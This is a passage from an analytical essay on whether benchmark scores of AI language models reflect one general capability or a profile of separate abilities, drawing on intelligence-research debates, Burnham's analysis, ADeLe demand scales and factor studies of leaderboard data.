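Gould also pointed out that an analyst can describe the same correlations with a different set of factors. The psychologist Louis Thurstone placed his factors near clusters of similar tests and obtained several separate abilities with no general factor. But as Kovacs and Conway note, these abilities turned out to be correlated with one another. This weakens Gould's argument, because psychologists again needed something to account for the correlations.

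The statistician Cosma Shalizi made the mathematical case in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007). If all the correlations in a table are positive, the table must have a general factor on which every test has a positive loading, so finding one shows only that the correlations are positive. The factor's size adds little more. When Shalizi generated a thousand random tables of positive correlations among five imaginary tests, a single factor accounted for 47 percent of the variance on average, about as much as *g* accounts for in many real intelligence tests.

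Shalizi then built a version of Thomson's model with 2,766 independent abilities and 11 tests. Only three abilities contributed to all 11 tests. In scores for 1,000 simulated people, one factor accounted for 48 percent of the variance and passed a standard check that no further factors were needed. The 48 percent was high by chance; the average over a thousand repetitions was 29 percent. Shalizi did not offer the model as a serious account of thought. He noted that real intelligence tests fail the check for a single factor, so this version of Thomson's model makes *g* look too strong.

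Test makers may also create some of the positive correlations. Shalizi argues that psychologists accept a new intelligence test partly because it correlates with the old ones. A test that did not correlate with them would probably never count as an intelligence test, however much thought it required.

He compares factor analysis to a stopped clock. If the clock shows twelve, it may be noon, but the clock is no evidence of that. Likewise, a general ability might exist without the correlations being a reason to believe in it. To find out whether it exists, he wants researchers to look at other features of the data or run new experiments.

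The blog post *P, a Statistical Myth* replies that this argument would also make gas pressure a myth. It imagines a steel vessel fitted with pistons of different sizes. The forces on the pistons rise and fall together, so someone could dismiss pressure as a summary of those forces. Yet physicists treat pressure as a real cause, even though it comes from the collisions of countless molecules. The comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a quantity produced by many small events cannot be real. But physicists can also heat the gas, predict the new pressure and check that every piston responds as expected, so they don't have to rely on correlations between pistons. A believer in general ability would need evidence from similar interventions.

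### Differences between test-takers and processes inside one

In 2003, Denny Borsboom and colleagues argued that a factor need not correspond to anything inside one person, because analysts calculate it from differences between people. A relation found between people can even be reversed within each person. For example, fast typists usually make fewer mistakes than slow ones, but any single typist who speeds up will make more.

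Kovacs and Conway apply this to an imaginary test-taker called John. Correlations support the claim that if John is better than most people at vocabulary, he is probably also better than most at mental rotation, but not the claim that he used the same general intelligence on both tests. Jensen, a leading defender of *g*, agreed that *g* is not a process in the mind, since researchers can find it only by comparing people. Kovacs and Conway add that the last survivor of a disaster would still be able to think but would no longer have a *g*.

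Evidence about what happens inside people has to come from elsewhere. Some brain injuries damage verbal ability and leave spatial ability intact, and others do the reverse, which would be surprising if both depended on one process. Average scores have also risen unevenly between generations, by as much as 15 IQ points on tests of abstract patterns but by only two or three points over half a century on vocabulary and arithmetic. Defenders of *g* can say that narrower abilities caused all these differences. Jensen suggested that *g* might be a common property of many processes, such as their speed. Researchers have found physical differences related to *g*, but one of the more promising, the condition of the brain's connecting tissue, explains only about 10 percent of the variance.

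A high ECI score is likewise no evidence that a model contains a general problem-solving component that it uses for both chemistry and programming. Researchers could look for such a component by disabling parts of a model and recording which scores fall. If disabling one part lowered every score equally, that part would be a candidate, although it might only be needed for something basic, such as reading the question.

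### When an abstraction is useful

Burden (2024) argues in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that reification, or treating an abstraction as a concrete thing, is not always a mistake. He points out that people routinely speak of gravity and of an object's centre of mass this way. The centre of mass of a ring is in the empty space in the middle, but a physicist can use it to predict how the ring will move. Burden asks whether researchers agree on what a construct means and whether there is evidence that it is valid, above all that it predicts future results.

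By this standard *g* does well. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, which also favors an explanation based on overlapping processes, reports that *g* predicts school achievement, job performance, income, health and lifespan. Around 2000, most researchers agreed that narrower abilities added little to these predictions. According to *Bifactor Models for Predicting Criteria by General and Specific Factors*, that agreement has since weakened because newer studies have found that narrower abilities sometimes help.

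This record is a good reason to use *g*, but it doesn't settle whether *g* is a trait. Shalizi accepts that IQ helps predict grades and salaries, and suggests that a score combining intelligence, fitness and good looks might predict success in life even better, though nobody would think that score measured one ability. A summary of many useful abilities should predict success wherever people need those abilities.

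The difference between a trait and a good summary matters to someone who wants to change outcomes, though it may hardly matter to someone who only wants to forecast them. If one ability governs all the scores, improving it will raise them all. If the overall score is an average of many abilities, a teacher or developer can raise it by improving a few, and the rest may not change.

### Burnham's two worlds

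In late 2025, Burnham examined this question for AI models in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. He used the scores behind the ECI, keeping benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight results. Many scores were missing, so he estimated each one from the five most similar cases, then ran a principal component analysis.

The first component accounted for about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, and among the most heavily weighted benchmarks they ranged from 0.30 for GPQA-Diamond's science questions to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Only one other component exceeded what random data would produce, and only barely. Filling in missing scores from similar cases may have made the scores look somewhat more orderly than they were.

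That smaller component had positive weights for benchmarks in which a model acts as an agent, for instance by operating a computer or doing office tasks, and negative weights for tests of vision and the hardest mathematics. Burnham had no good name for this combination until a colleague looked at it and said "it's Claude". The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. Lee later compared GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1 and found a similar contrast between mathematics and software engineering.

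Burnham describes two possible worlds that could produce the large first component. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving each one takes separate work. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers choose to fund all the improvements at once, and the scores rise together.

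AI systems have differed in how broad their abilities are. AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict ordinary text from the web and then outperformed specialized programs on many language tasks.

Burnham thinks the Claude component is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's concentration on programming and agentic work did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. He gives more weight to the fact that developers spend heavily on training data for particular industries, which would be less necessary if one kind of training improved everything. But he admits that developers might do this and still get large benefits in other areas.

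Other explanations lie between his two worlds. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* notes that language models learn from much of the same internet text, that each new model is designed to improve on earlier ones, and that laboratories train with well-known benchmarks in mind. Human test-takers are not related in these ways. Factor studies can remove some of these influences by adjusting for a model's size or release date, but they cannot remove the effect of a developer's decision to improve many skills at once.

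The two worlds imply different forecasts. In the contingent world, an index can keep rising for years, but only while developers have the money, data and computing power to improve each ability. Skills that nobody pays to improve would fall behind, and the index would not show this if its benchmarks covered only the skills developers had chosen to work on. In the deep world, the neglected skills would improve as well.

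### Why machines allow an experiment

Developers can make two identical copies of an AI model, train one further on a single skill, and run both on the whole suite. This experiment is impossible with children, who can't be copied. Because the model's copies start out the same, any difference in their scores beyond chance comes from the extra training. The comparison also avoids Borsboom's problem, because it follows a change within one model.

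The theories in this section predict different results, even where they predict similar correlations. The figures below come from the simplest version of each, with every test or ability treated alike:

| Explanation | Correlation between tests | Gain on each other test, compared with the gain on the trained one |
|---|---|---|
| One ability, which the training raises | 0.79 | 100% |
| Overlapping elements, with each test using 79% of them | 0.79 | 79% |
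| Sixteen abilities that help each other grow | 0.51 | 17% |
| Separate abilities that developers improve together | 0.79 | 0% |

If the tests draw on overlapping elements, training for one test strengthens all 790 elements behind it, and any other test uses about 624 of them. If abilities reinforce one another, as in mutualism, raising the limit of one ability by 1 point eventually raises that ability by 1.14 points and each of the others by 0.19. If the abilities are separate, the correlation comes entirely from differences between developers, such as their budgets, so training a model on one skill does not improve its other skills.

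The experiment is therefore more useful for identifying the contingent world than for choosing between Spearman and Thomson, whose predictions are close when tests overlap heavily. A result of zero could also mislead, because Spearman thought every test involved a specific ability as well as the general one, and narrow training might improve only the specific ability. Developers would have to try several kinds of training, including some meant to improve reasoning in general, before concluding that nothing carries over. Researchers have begun to run such training experiments.

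Burnham proposes a simpler check, which is to find an unusual benchmark that no model has trained on and see whether scores on it follow the first component. Outsiders rarely know what was in a model's training data, however, so it is hard for them to tell what would be unusual for it. Developers can run the check on their own models, and outside researchers can run it on open models whose training data is public. Burnham also suspects that benchmarks on which the best models do badly attract more attention, which could make the available selection misleading.

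## The view that capability is a profile and not a single quantity

Two models can have the same total score even if one is strong in mathematics but unreliable about facts and the other is the reverse. On the profile view, a model has several abilities that can vary separately, so an evaluator should report a level for each. People who hold this view can accept that benchmark scores have a large general factor, but they argue that few users need the average of everything a model can do, and that an average can hide a weakness in the one ability a task depends on.

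### Thurstone and the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

In 1938 Louis Thurstone analysed more than fifty tests taken by 240 university students and identified seven "primary mental abilities": verbal comprehension, word fluency, work with numbers, spatial visualization, memory, perceptual speed and reasoning. Test scores correlate less strongly among university students than among schoolchildren, which made this result more likely. He later tested schoolchildren and accepted that a general factor could account for the correlations among his seven abilities.

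Psychologists eventually combined the two ideas in a layered model, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which is now the leading account of how human abilities are organized. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarizes a version with over 80 narrow abilities at the bottom, 16 broad abilities (such as reasoning about new problems and visual processing) in the middle, and a general factor at the top. John Carroll kept the general factor, but John Horn rejected it.

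Test scores can reflect both a general factor and a profile of broad abilities. Suppose each test correlates at 0.8 with its broad ability, and each broad ability correlates at 0.7 with the general factor. Two tests of the same ability then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, and two tests of different abilities correlate at 0.64 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.31. All the correlations are positive, but the general factor accounts for only 49 percent of the variance in each broad ability.

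Dividing the lower correlation by the higher one gives that 49 percent. For Epoch AI's pairs of benchmarks, the correlation is 0.68 between categories and 0.79 within them, so the same division gives 86 percent. By this rough estimate, separate abilities can explain much less of the variation in scores among language models than among the people in the example. But models released at about the same time may have more distinct profiles than the models in Epoch AI's sample, which spans several years.

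### Three factors in early language models

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, looked for broad abilities in the results of 29 language models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public suite. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Using a method that balances fit against simplicity, they selected three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Together these accounted for 82 percent of the variance.

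Comprehension correlated with reasoning at 0.51 and with language modelling at 0.43. Language modelling and reasoning correlated at only 0.22, and with so few models the true correlation could have been zero. Instruction tuning, which is extra training in following requests, was associated with better reasoning but worse language modelling. BLOOM, an open model without this training, had one of the highest scores for language modelling and an average score for reasoning.

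The language modelling tasks measured how well a model predicts text, as pretraining loss does. Their weak link with reasoning is therefore a problem for the view that better prediction produces general capability. Supporters of that view could reply that researchers should measure prediction before instruction tuning, which deliberately changes what a model writes.

Twenty-nine models are few for a factor analysis, and the three-factor solution fitted the data poorly by the usual standards. A second method, better suited to small samples, also gave three factors. The names given to the factors are less certain, because the two tasks most closely tied to "reasoning", ahead of mathematics, tested whether models repeat popular falsehoods and whether they show social bias. Later studies of other models have found one or two factors.

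### How ADeLe measures a profile

Factor analysis infers abilities from differences among many models. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) instead start with a list of abilities and rate how much of each ability a question demands. They call their method ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels".

It has 18 scales. Eleven are for general abilities, such as attention, logical reasoning and recognizing the limits of one's knowledge, and five are for areas of knowledge, such as the natural sciences. The other two are for other sources of difficulty, namely how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. A separate rating records how hard the answer is to guess.

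For each scale, a rubric describes levels from 0 to "5 or above", with three example questions per level. In one classic puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look. This puzzle might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. On a sample of questions, its ratings agreed well with levels five people settled on together.

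To find a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues use only questions on which no other demand is higher. A question at level 3 for logic and level 5 for chemistry does not count towards logic, because a model might fail it for lack of chemistry. They then plot the model's success rate at each level and fit an S-shaped curve that falls as the demand rises:

p(l) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(l − A)))

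Here *l* is the level of demand, *k* is the steepness of the curve, and *A* is the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Zhou and colleagues define the ability as the area under this curve from level 0 upwards, which is A + ln(1 + e^(−kA))/k. If *A* is 4.3 and *k* is 1, the area is 4.31, so for most models the ability is close to *A*. The area is always positive, even though *A* could be negative for a very weak model.

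An ability measured this way depends less on the mix of questions than an average does. Llama-3.1-405B, an open model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in the natural sciences and answered 62 percent of the relevant questions correctly. If an evaluator repeated the hardest questions hundreds of times, the model's average would drop below 40 percent. Its success rate at each level of difficulty would not change, so its ability would still be 4.3.

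The scales are less reliable at the top. The battery has few good questions at level 5 or above, and the researchers assume that every model's success rate falls to zero by level 20. This assumed point gets half the total weight when they fit the curve, so ability scores above 5, which the best models have, depend partly on the assumption.

### What the profiles showed

Zhou and colleagues measured 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. Larger models had higher levels on the knowledge scales. Models trained to reason at length, even small ones, did better in logic, quantitative reasoning, picking out relevant information and understanding other minds. Size and reasoning training therefore changed different parts of the profile, as the profile view predicts. The result for understanding other minds is less certain because it rests on only about 300 questions.

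Profiles can also explain results that seem to conflict. One DeepSeek model scored 90.5 percent on GSM8K's school-level word problems and 13.3 percent on a set of hard olympiad mathematics, although both supposedly test mathematical reasoning. Its ability levels in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K question requires levels of 2, 1 and 0 on these scales, while the olympiad problems require about 4 and sometimes 5. The model scored similarly on an easier olympiad set (61.8 percent) and the science benchmark GPQA (59.1 percent), although GPQA requires less reasoning and more scientific knowledge.

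A benchmark's name is a poor guide to the ability it measures. Zhou and colleagues counted a benchmark as sensitive to an ability if its questions demanded at least level 2 of that ability on average and varied enough in the level they demanded. None of the 20 benchmarks was sensitive to exactly the abilities its makers claimed it tested. A civil service examination meant to test logical reasoning was instead sensitive to knowledge of the applied and social sciences. Sorting benchmarks by name to build a capability profile may therefore produce misleading labels.

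### Predicting success on unfamiliar tasks

If the scales describe real requirements, they should help predict which new questions a model will answer correctly. For each of the 15 models, the researchers trained a small program to estimate the model's chance of success from a question's 19 ratings. They compared it with a program that used numerical summaries of the question's words, and with a Llama model trained to make the same prediction from the full text.

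The first number in each cell below is the chance that the program gives a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The number in brackets is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates.

| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Word summaries | Trained Llama model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.84 (0.04) |
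| Unfamiliar tasks | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.79 (0.08) |
| Unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.75 (0.04) | 0.48 (0.11) | 0.69 (0.12) |

The ratings were no better than the trained Llama model at distinguishing successes from failures on familiar tasks. They had a clearer advantage on unfamiliar benchmarks, and their probabilities were more accurate throughout. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports about 88 percent accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. This appears to be the 0.88 score for predicting GPT-4o's results on familiar tasks, which is not a percentage of correct predictions. The score on unfamiliar benchmarks was 0.83.

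The programs learned from each model's past results and never used its 18 ability levels. Zhou and colleagues also tested a formula that uses them. It converts the difference between each ability and the matching demand into a probability, then averages the probabilities. The formula scored 0.74 with an ordinary average and 0.76 with one that gives low probabilities more influence. Giving them more influence makes sense if a single missing ability can cause a failure, but it improved the score only slightly.

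Six of the 19 ratings predicted nearly as well as the full set, scoring 0.81 on familiar tasks and 0.74 on unfamiliar benchmarks. Three ratings scored 0.74 and 0.64, though they describe only how unusual, long and guessable a question is. Some of the method's success therefore comes from the form of the questions and not from dividing capability into parts.

### Why factor studies disagree

The ADeLe Team argued in 2026 that studies find different numbers of factors because they analyze different models and use too narrow a range of tests. Factor analysis detects an ability only if the models in the sample differ in it. If every model writes grammatical English, grammar produces no differences in scores and no factor, however important it is. The same is true of an ability that every model lacks. New generations of AI models can also arrive within months, whereas human abilities change slowly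 between generations.

This is a sound reason not to treat the number of factors as the number of abilities. But the team goes too far in calling it inconsistent to say that models have only one to three underlying capabilities and are also uneven. A general factor that accounts for 75 percent of the variance still leaves 25 percent for uneven strengths.

The team makes a similar objection to the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose scale can shift when Epoch AI adds models or benchmarks. An ADeLe profile uses only one model's results, so adding other models doesn't change it, but it does depend on the researchers' choice of scales and on GPT-4o's ratings.

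### When a model does not know the answer

ADeLe's predictions relied most on its rating of how much a question requires a model to recognize what it can and can't answer correctly. Leading models differ greatly in this respect. Artificial Analysis tests it with AA-Omniscience, where models may decline to answer. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, guessed on 59 percent of the questions it could not answer correctly. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had guessed on only 4 percent of such questions in October.

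Astra nevertheless ranks higher on the company's Intelligence Index. Avoiding wrong guesses counts for 5 percent of the index, so a difference of 55 percentage points changes the overall score by only 2.75 points, and Astra's higher scores elsewhere more than make up for it.

Suppose Astra answered 60 of 100 questions correctly and Argon 50. Astra would guess wrong on 59 percent of the other 40, or about 24 questions, while Argon would give 2 wrong answers. A little over 70 percent of Astra's answers would be right, compared with 96 percent of Argon's. Astra would give 10 more right answers but about 22 more wrong ones, so Argon would be the better choice whenever a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Someone collecting ideas might prefer Astra, but a lawyer looking up cases probably would not.

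Guessing is partly a habit that developers can change by training a model to decline more often, as someone who believes in a single general capability could point out. But a model that declined at random would also lose correct answers. To guess rarely and still answer what it knows, a model has to distinguish the questions it can answer from those it can't. A model can also get a high overall score without guessing often. Gemini 4 Carbon led the Intelligence Index in late October and guessed on 11 percent of the questions it could not answer correctly.

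### A human profile as a definition of AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a profile to decide when AI has reached human level. It defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the range and skill of a well-educated adult's thinking. The profile covers ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which co-author Kevin McGrew helped develop. Each ability is worth 10 points, which evaluators award for tasks adapted from human tests.

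| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, but the table still illustrates the method. GPT-5's total rose by 30 points while its score for storing new long-term memories stayed at zero. The total also reduces the profile to a single number, and several critics object to how it combines the scores.

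*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that a simple average lets exceptional strength in one ability hide the complete absence of another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, gives the example of a system that scores 90 percent for speed and zero for memory storage. Its speed earns 9 points, although people might hesitate to call a system generally intelligent if it can't retain anything new.

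GPT-5's total depends heavily on how the ten scores are averaged. If memory storage had 30 percent of the weight and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, the total would fall from 57 to 44. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would be zero because GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage. A total of zero fits the definition, even if it seems too harsh for a model with full marks in mathematics and writing, because a well-educated adult who could form no new memories would need constant help.

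Other objections concern the use of human categories. Psychologists arrived at the ten abilities by studying how people differ, and AI models may differ in other ways. Zhou and colleagues wrote in 2025 that working memory and processing speed are not very informative categories for AI. A model's speed depends partly on the hardware that runs it. Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical and sensory abilities such as touch because they wanted to measure only the mind. Human categories are easier to defend for comparing models with people, which is the purpose of Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, than for explaining how a model works.

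*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the fixed list with preventing evaluators from choosing favourable subjects after seeing the results. It also notes that the definition requires a model to cover many areas but does not require it to handle unfamiliar conditions.

### Whether each ability raises the same question

A critic who agrees that one number hides too much can still ask why ten or eighteen numbers are better founded. "On-the-spot reasoning" in the table combines deduction, induction, planning, understanding other people's beliefs and adapting to unstated rules. GPT-5's 7 points don't show which of these it was good at. An evaluator could score planning separately, but a model might also be good at planning a journey and bad at planning an experiment. Thomson's argument about overlapping elements also applies to a set of reasoning tests.

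Supporters of profiles can answer that a division is worth making when it improves predictions. The ADeLe Team reports that the initial choice of abilities matters little as long as researchers check how well it predicts each model's results. On this view, a profile is a practical tool, and nobody has to show that capability really has 18 parts. Evaluators also have a reason to stop dividing an ability when further division no longer improves predictions.

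Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, object to explaining performance by hidden abilities. They represent unseen "intelligence" as a list of numbers of any length, so their objection covers profiles as well as a single general capability. They propose measuring "generality" instead, meaning how broadly and reliably a model performs. They start with the model's average performance over a varied range of tasks, then examine how its success rate changes with difficulty.

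Suppose tasks range in difficulty from 0 to 10. One model solves everything below 5 and nothing above, and another solves half the tasks at every level. Both average 50 percent, but users can rely on the first model for easy tasks. Dhar and colleagues express this difference through the spread of success over difficulty:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

Here ψ(h) is the success rate at difficulty *h*, and h̄ is the average difficulty, weighted by success. Generality is 1/S, which is 0.31 for the first model and 0.15 for the second. Generality has to be reported with the average, because a much weaker model that solved only tasks below difficulty 2 would have a generality of 1.22.

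This proposal avoids claims about what is inside a model, but someone still has to choose the range of tasks and rank them in a single order of difficulty. For the DeepSeek model, GPQA was slightly harder than the easier olympiad problems. A model with more scientific knowledge and weaker mathematics could find the olympiad problems much harder. If the order of difficulty changes from model to model, a single curve can make a model look unreliable when it is only strong in different subjects.

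## What the score tables show about the number and nature of factors

A profile is worth reporting only if models differ in more than one way. Four recent studies look for such differences in tables of benchmark scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) and *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analyze thousands of open models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (David Krakauer) follows a few dozen well-known models from 2019 to 2025. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) uses newer models and includes benchmarks that imitate paid professional work.

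| Study | Sample | Method | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | 4,395 open models, 19 tasks from one benchmark | Factor analysis with and without model size | Adjusting for size lowers the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48 |
| Hardy and colleagues | More than 4,000 open models, about 20,700 questions from six benchmarks | Comparison of six factor structures | A general factor plus one factor per benchmark is the best compromise, but fits imperfectly |
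| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 39 models, 14 benchmarks | Principal components in four successive periods | The first component's share is 92% in one period and 64% in the last |
| Zhu | 421 model configurations, 96 of them with scores on all 12 benchmarks | Factor analysis adjusted for release date, and prediction of hidden benchmarks | One factor passes the test for inclusion, but three factors predict better than an average |

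### Rules for counting factors

A table of correlations among twelve benchmarks has twelve eigenvalues, one for each possible factor, and an analyst has to decide how many factors to keep. Henry Kaiser's 1960 rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, because such a factor accounts for more variance than a single test. But random numbers also produce some eigenvalues above 1, since unrelated tests correlate slightly by chance in any finite sample.

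Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, compares the real table with many random ones of the same size. A factor counts only if its eigenvalue is larger than the matching eigenvalue in 95 percent of the random tables. The AGC-Bench study of machine creativity uses this method.

Other rules compare how well whole statistical models fit. One is the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = d ln m − 2 ln ℓ

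Here *d* is the number of quantities estimated in the statistical model, *m* is the number of test-takers, and ℓ is the likelihood of the data under the best-fitting estimates. Lower values are better, so an extra factor has to improve the fit enough to justify the quantities it adds.

These rules can give different numbers of factors for the same table. In Zhu's 96 complete cases, the first eigenvalue was 9.53, far above the random threshold of 1.79, and the second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. Parallel analysis and Kaiser's rule both kept one factor, but the BIC selected four.

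Parallel analysis is less likely to detect a second factor when the first is very large. The twelve eigenvalues must add up to 12, so the first left only 2.47 for the other eleven. The second needed 64 percent of that remainder to pass and had 37 percent, which is still a large share for one factor out of eleven. A count of one therefore means that no other factor was large enough to pass, but smaller ones may still exist.

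### Adjusting for model size

Kearns took his scores from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on Hugging Face that stopped accepting models in March 2025. Ilić and Gignac used an earlier version of it. Kearns analyzed only the scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks such as detecting sarcasm and working out which shape a piece of drawing code produces.

The 19 tasks had an average rank correlation of 0.64. Two tasks that both involve looking up attributes in a list correlated at 0.93. A task about sports and a puzzle about who is telling the truth correlated at only 0.11.

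Kearns wanted to know how much of this agreement came from model size. For each task, he fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from the logarithm of its number of parameters. He then correlated the parts of the scores that the curves did not explain. Size accounted for 12 to 52 percent of the variance, depending on the task. After the adjustment, the average correlation between tasks was 0.48, and a few pairs had slightly negative correlations.

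Size therefore explains part of the agreement but not most of it. However, parameter count is a crude measure, because two models of equal size can differ greatly in the amount and quality of their training data. Adjusting for size does not remove the effect of those differences on the scores.

Kearns also built a model in which size affects abilities and abilities affect scores. For an AI model with *n* parameters, it has two steps:

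ability_k = w_k · ln n + remainder_k

score_i = Σ L_ik · ability_k + error_i

Here w_k is the effect of size on ability *k*, and L_ik is how strongly task *i* depends on that ability. The remainder lets two models of equal size differ in ability, and the error term accounts for variation specific to a single task. Before fitting this statistical model, Kearns transformed the scores so that S-shaped relationships became straight lines.

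An ordinary factor analysis of the untransformed scores produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 percent of the variance the tasks shared. In the new model, the three largest factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 percent. Kearns concludes that the general factor was illusory and was a proxy for size.

His own results suggest another explanation. When he transformed the scores but left size out of the model, the three largest factors accounted for 41, 37 and 14 percent, so the dominant factor had split up before he added size. He also allowed the factors to correlate with one another, so those correlations may have absorbed a general element, as happened with Thurstone's primary abilities. The usual measures of fit were slightly better without size, while the BIC was better with it.

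Kearns tested prediction by hiding one task at a time and estimating each model's abilities from the other 18. He used the lowest-scoring 80 percent of models to learn how those abilities related to scores on the hidden task, then predicted the scores of the top 20 percent. The test is demanding because the predictions go beyond the range of scores used for learning.

| Basis of the prediction | Average squared error |
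|---|---|
| Abilities from Kearns's model | 1.16 |
| Principal components | 1.47 |
| Size alone | 3.56 |

Kearns's model did better than principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). About 70 percent of its average advantage came from a single task about the timing of events. It more clearly outperformed predictions based on parameter count, with lower error on all 19 tasks. Scores on other tasks therefore contain a great deal of information that a parameter count does not.

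### Six structures for the same answers

Hardy and colleagues used nearly the same AI models as Kearns, from the same leaderboard, so their results are not an independent check on Kearns's. But they analyzed answers to individual questions and included all six of the leaderboard's benchmarks. They repeatedly drew small random samples of questions from every benchmark and fitted six possible structures to each sample.

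The comparative fit index (CFI) in the table below is 0 if a structure explains the correlations no better than assuming the questions are unrelated, and 1 if it explains them perfectly. The SRMR, in the next column, measures the typical gap between predicted and actual correlations. The last column shows how well a structure separates right answers from wrong ones in data not used to fit it, on the same scale as the ADeLe predictions (0.5 is no better than guessing).

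| Structure | CFI | SRMR | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated factors, one per benchmark | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.90 |
| A general factor that acts through benchmark factors | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| Correlated factors, one per benchmark | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| A general factor plus unrelated benchmark factors | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.95 |
| A general factor plus correlated benchmark factors | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.77 |

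A structure with six unrelated factors, one per benchmark, fits the correlations very badly, so the benchmarks clearly do not measure six independent abilities. It still predicts answers well, probably because a model's ability on one benchmark is enough to predict its other answers on that benchmark. The structure with the highest CFI predicts answers much worse, which suggests that it is flexible enough to fit chance patterns in the data.

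Hardy and colleagues preferred the bifactor model, which has a general factor plus unrelated benchmark factors. Its CFI of 0.84 is below the customary minimum of 0.95, and its SRMR of 0.11 is above the customary maximum of 0.08. A third measure of fit was acceptable. The customary limits come from studies with far fewer test-takers, so missing them is not decisive evidence against the model.

The researchers also shuffled the questions among the benchmarks at random, so that each benchmark factor covered an arbitrary mixture, and fitted the bifactor model again. The CFI fell only from 0.84 to 0.80, still higher than the 0.76 for a single factor. Nearly half of the bifactor model's advantage over one factor therefore comes from its extra flexibility rather than from how the questions are grouped into benchmarks. In human data, bifactor models also tend to exaggerate the general factor, and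 Hardy and colleagues note that nobody has studied whether they do so for language models.

### Why related questions undermine a simple total

Counting correct answers works best if, among models of equal ability, success on one question is unrelated to success on another. Psychologists call this condition local independence. Some questions remained correlated even after Hardy and colleagues had allowed for the factors, so the condition failed under all six structures. Such correlations can happen when two questions are near-duplicates or share an answer format that some models handle badly.

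Suppose each of 100 questions contributes an error with a variance of 1. If the errors are independent, their average has a variance of 1/100, or 0.01. If every pair of errors correlates at 0.1, the variance is

(1 + 99 × 0.1) / 100 = 0.109

This is eleven times as large, and with a thousand such questions it would still be 0.101. An evaluator who assumed independence would report a margin of error less than a third of the correct one. Adding questions would make the test look more precise, but they would keep measuring the same shared quirk.

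Hardy and colleagues then ranked the models by their general factor, after allowing for related questions, tuning methods and who had submitted each model. The new ranking correlated at 0.86 with the leaderboard, and about 90 percent of models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one of the roughly 40 models in the top 1 percent did. The change would matter little to someone looking for a reasonably good model, but which models came out on top depended heavily on how the scores were combined.

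Model size was linked to about 40 percent of the variance in leaderboard scores and the contributor to about 9 percent, but these figures come from separate parts of the analysis and should not be added together. Architecture, the basic design of a model, accounted for only 4 percent. The contributor is mainly the account that submitted a model, and it serves as a proxy for training data and methods that the leaderboard does not record. Its share complicates comparisons between architectures but can help show whose training methods work.

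Model size was related mostly to the general factor. A tenfold increase in parameters went with a rise of 1.05 units in that factor and 0.52 in the factor specific to MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. For the other five benchmark factors, the change was between −0.08 and 0.13. So larger models did better on hard science questions almost entirely because they scored higher on the general factor.

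Kearns treats the link between size and the general factor as a reason to doubt the factor, whereas Hardy and colleagues regard the factor as real and stable. The link alone doesn't show who is right. If developers make models more capable by making them larger, any good measure of capability will correlate with size, just as children's height correlates with age without being only a measure of age. If the factor were only size, models of equal size would not differ on it. Kearns's average correlation of 0.48 after the adjustment is evidence that they do.

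### What four models can show

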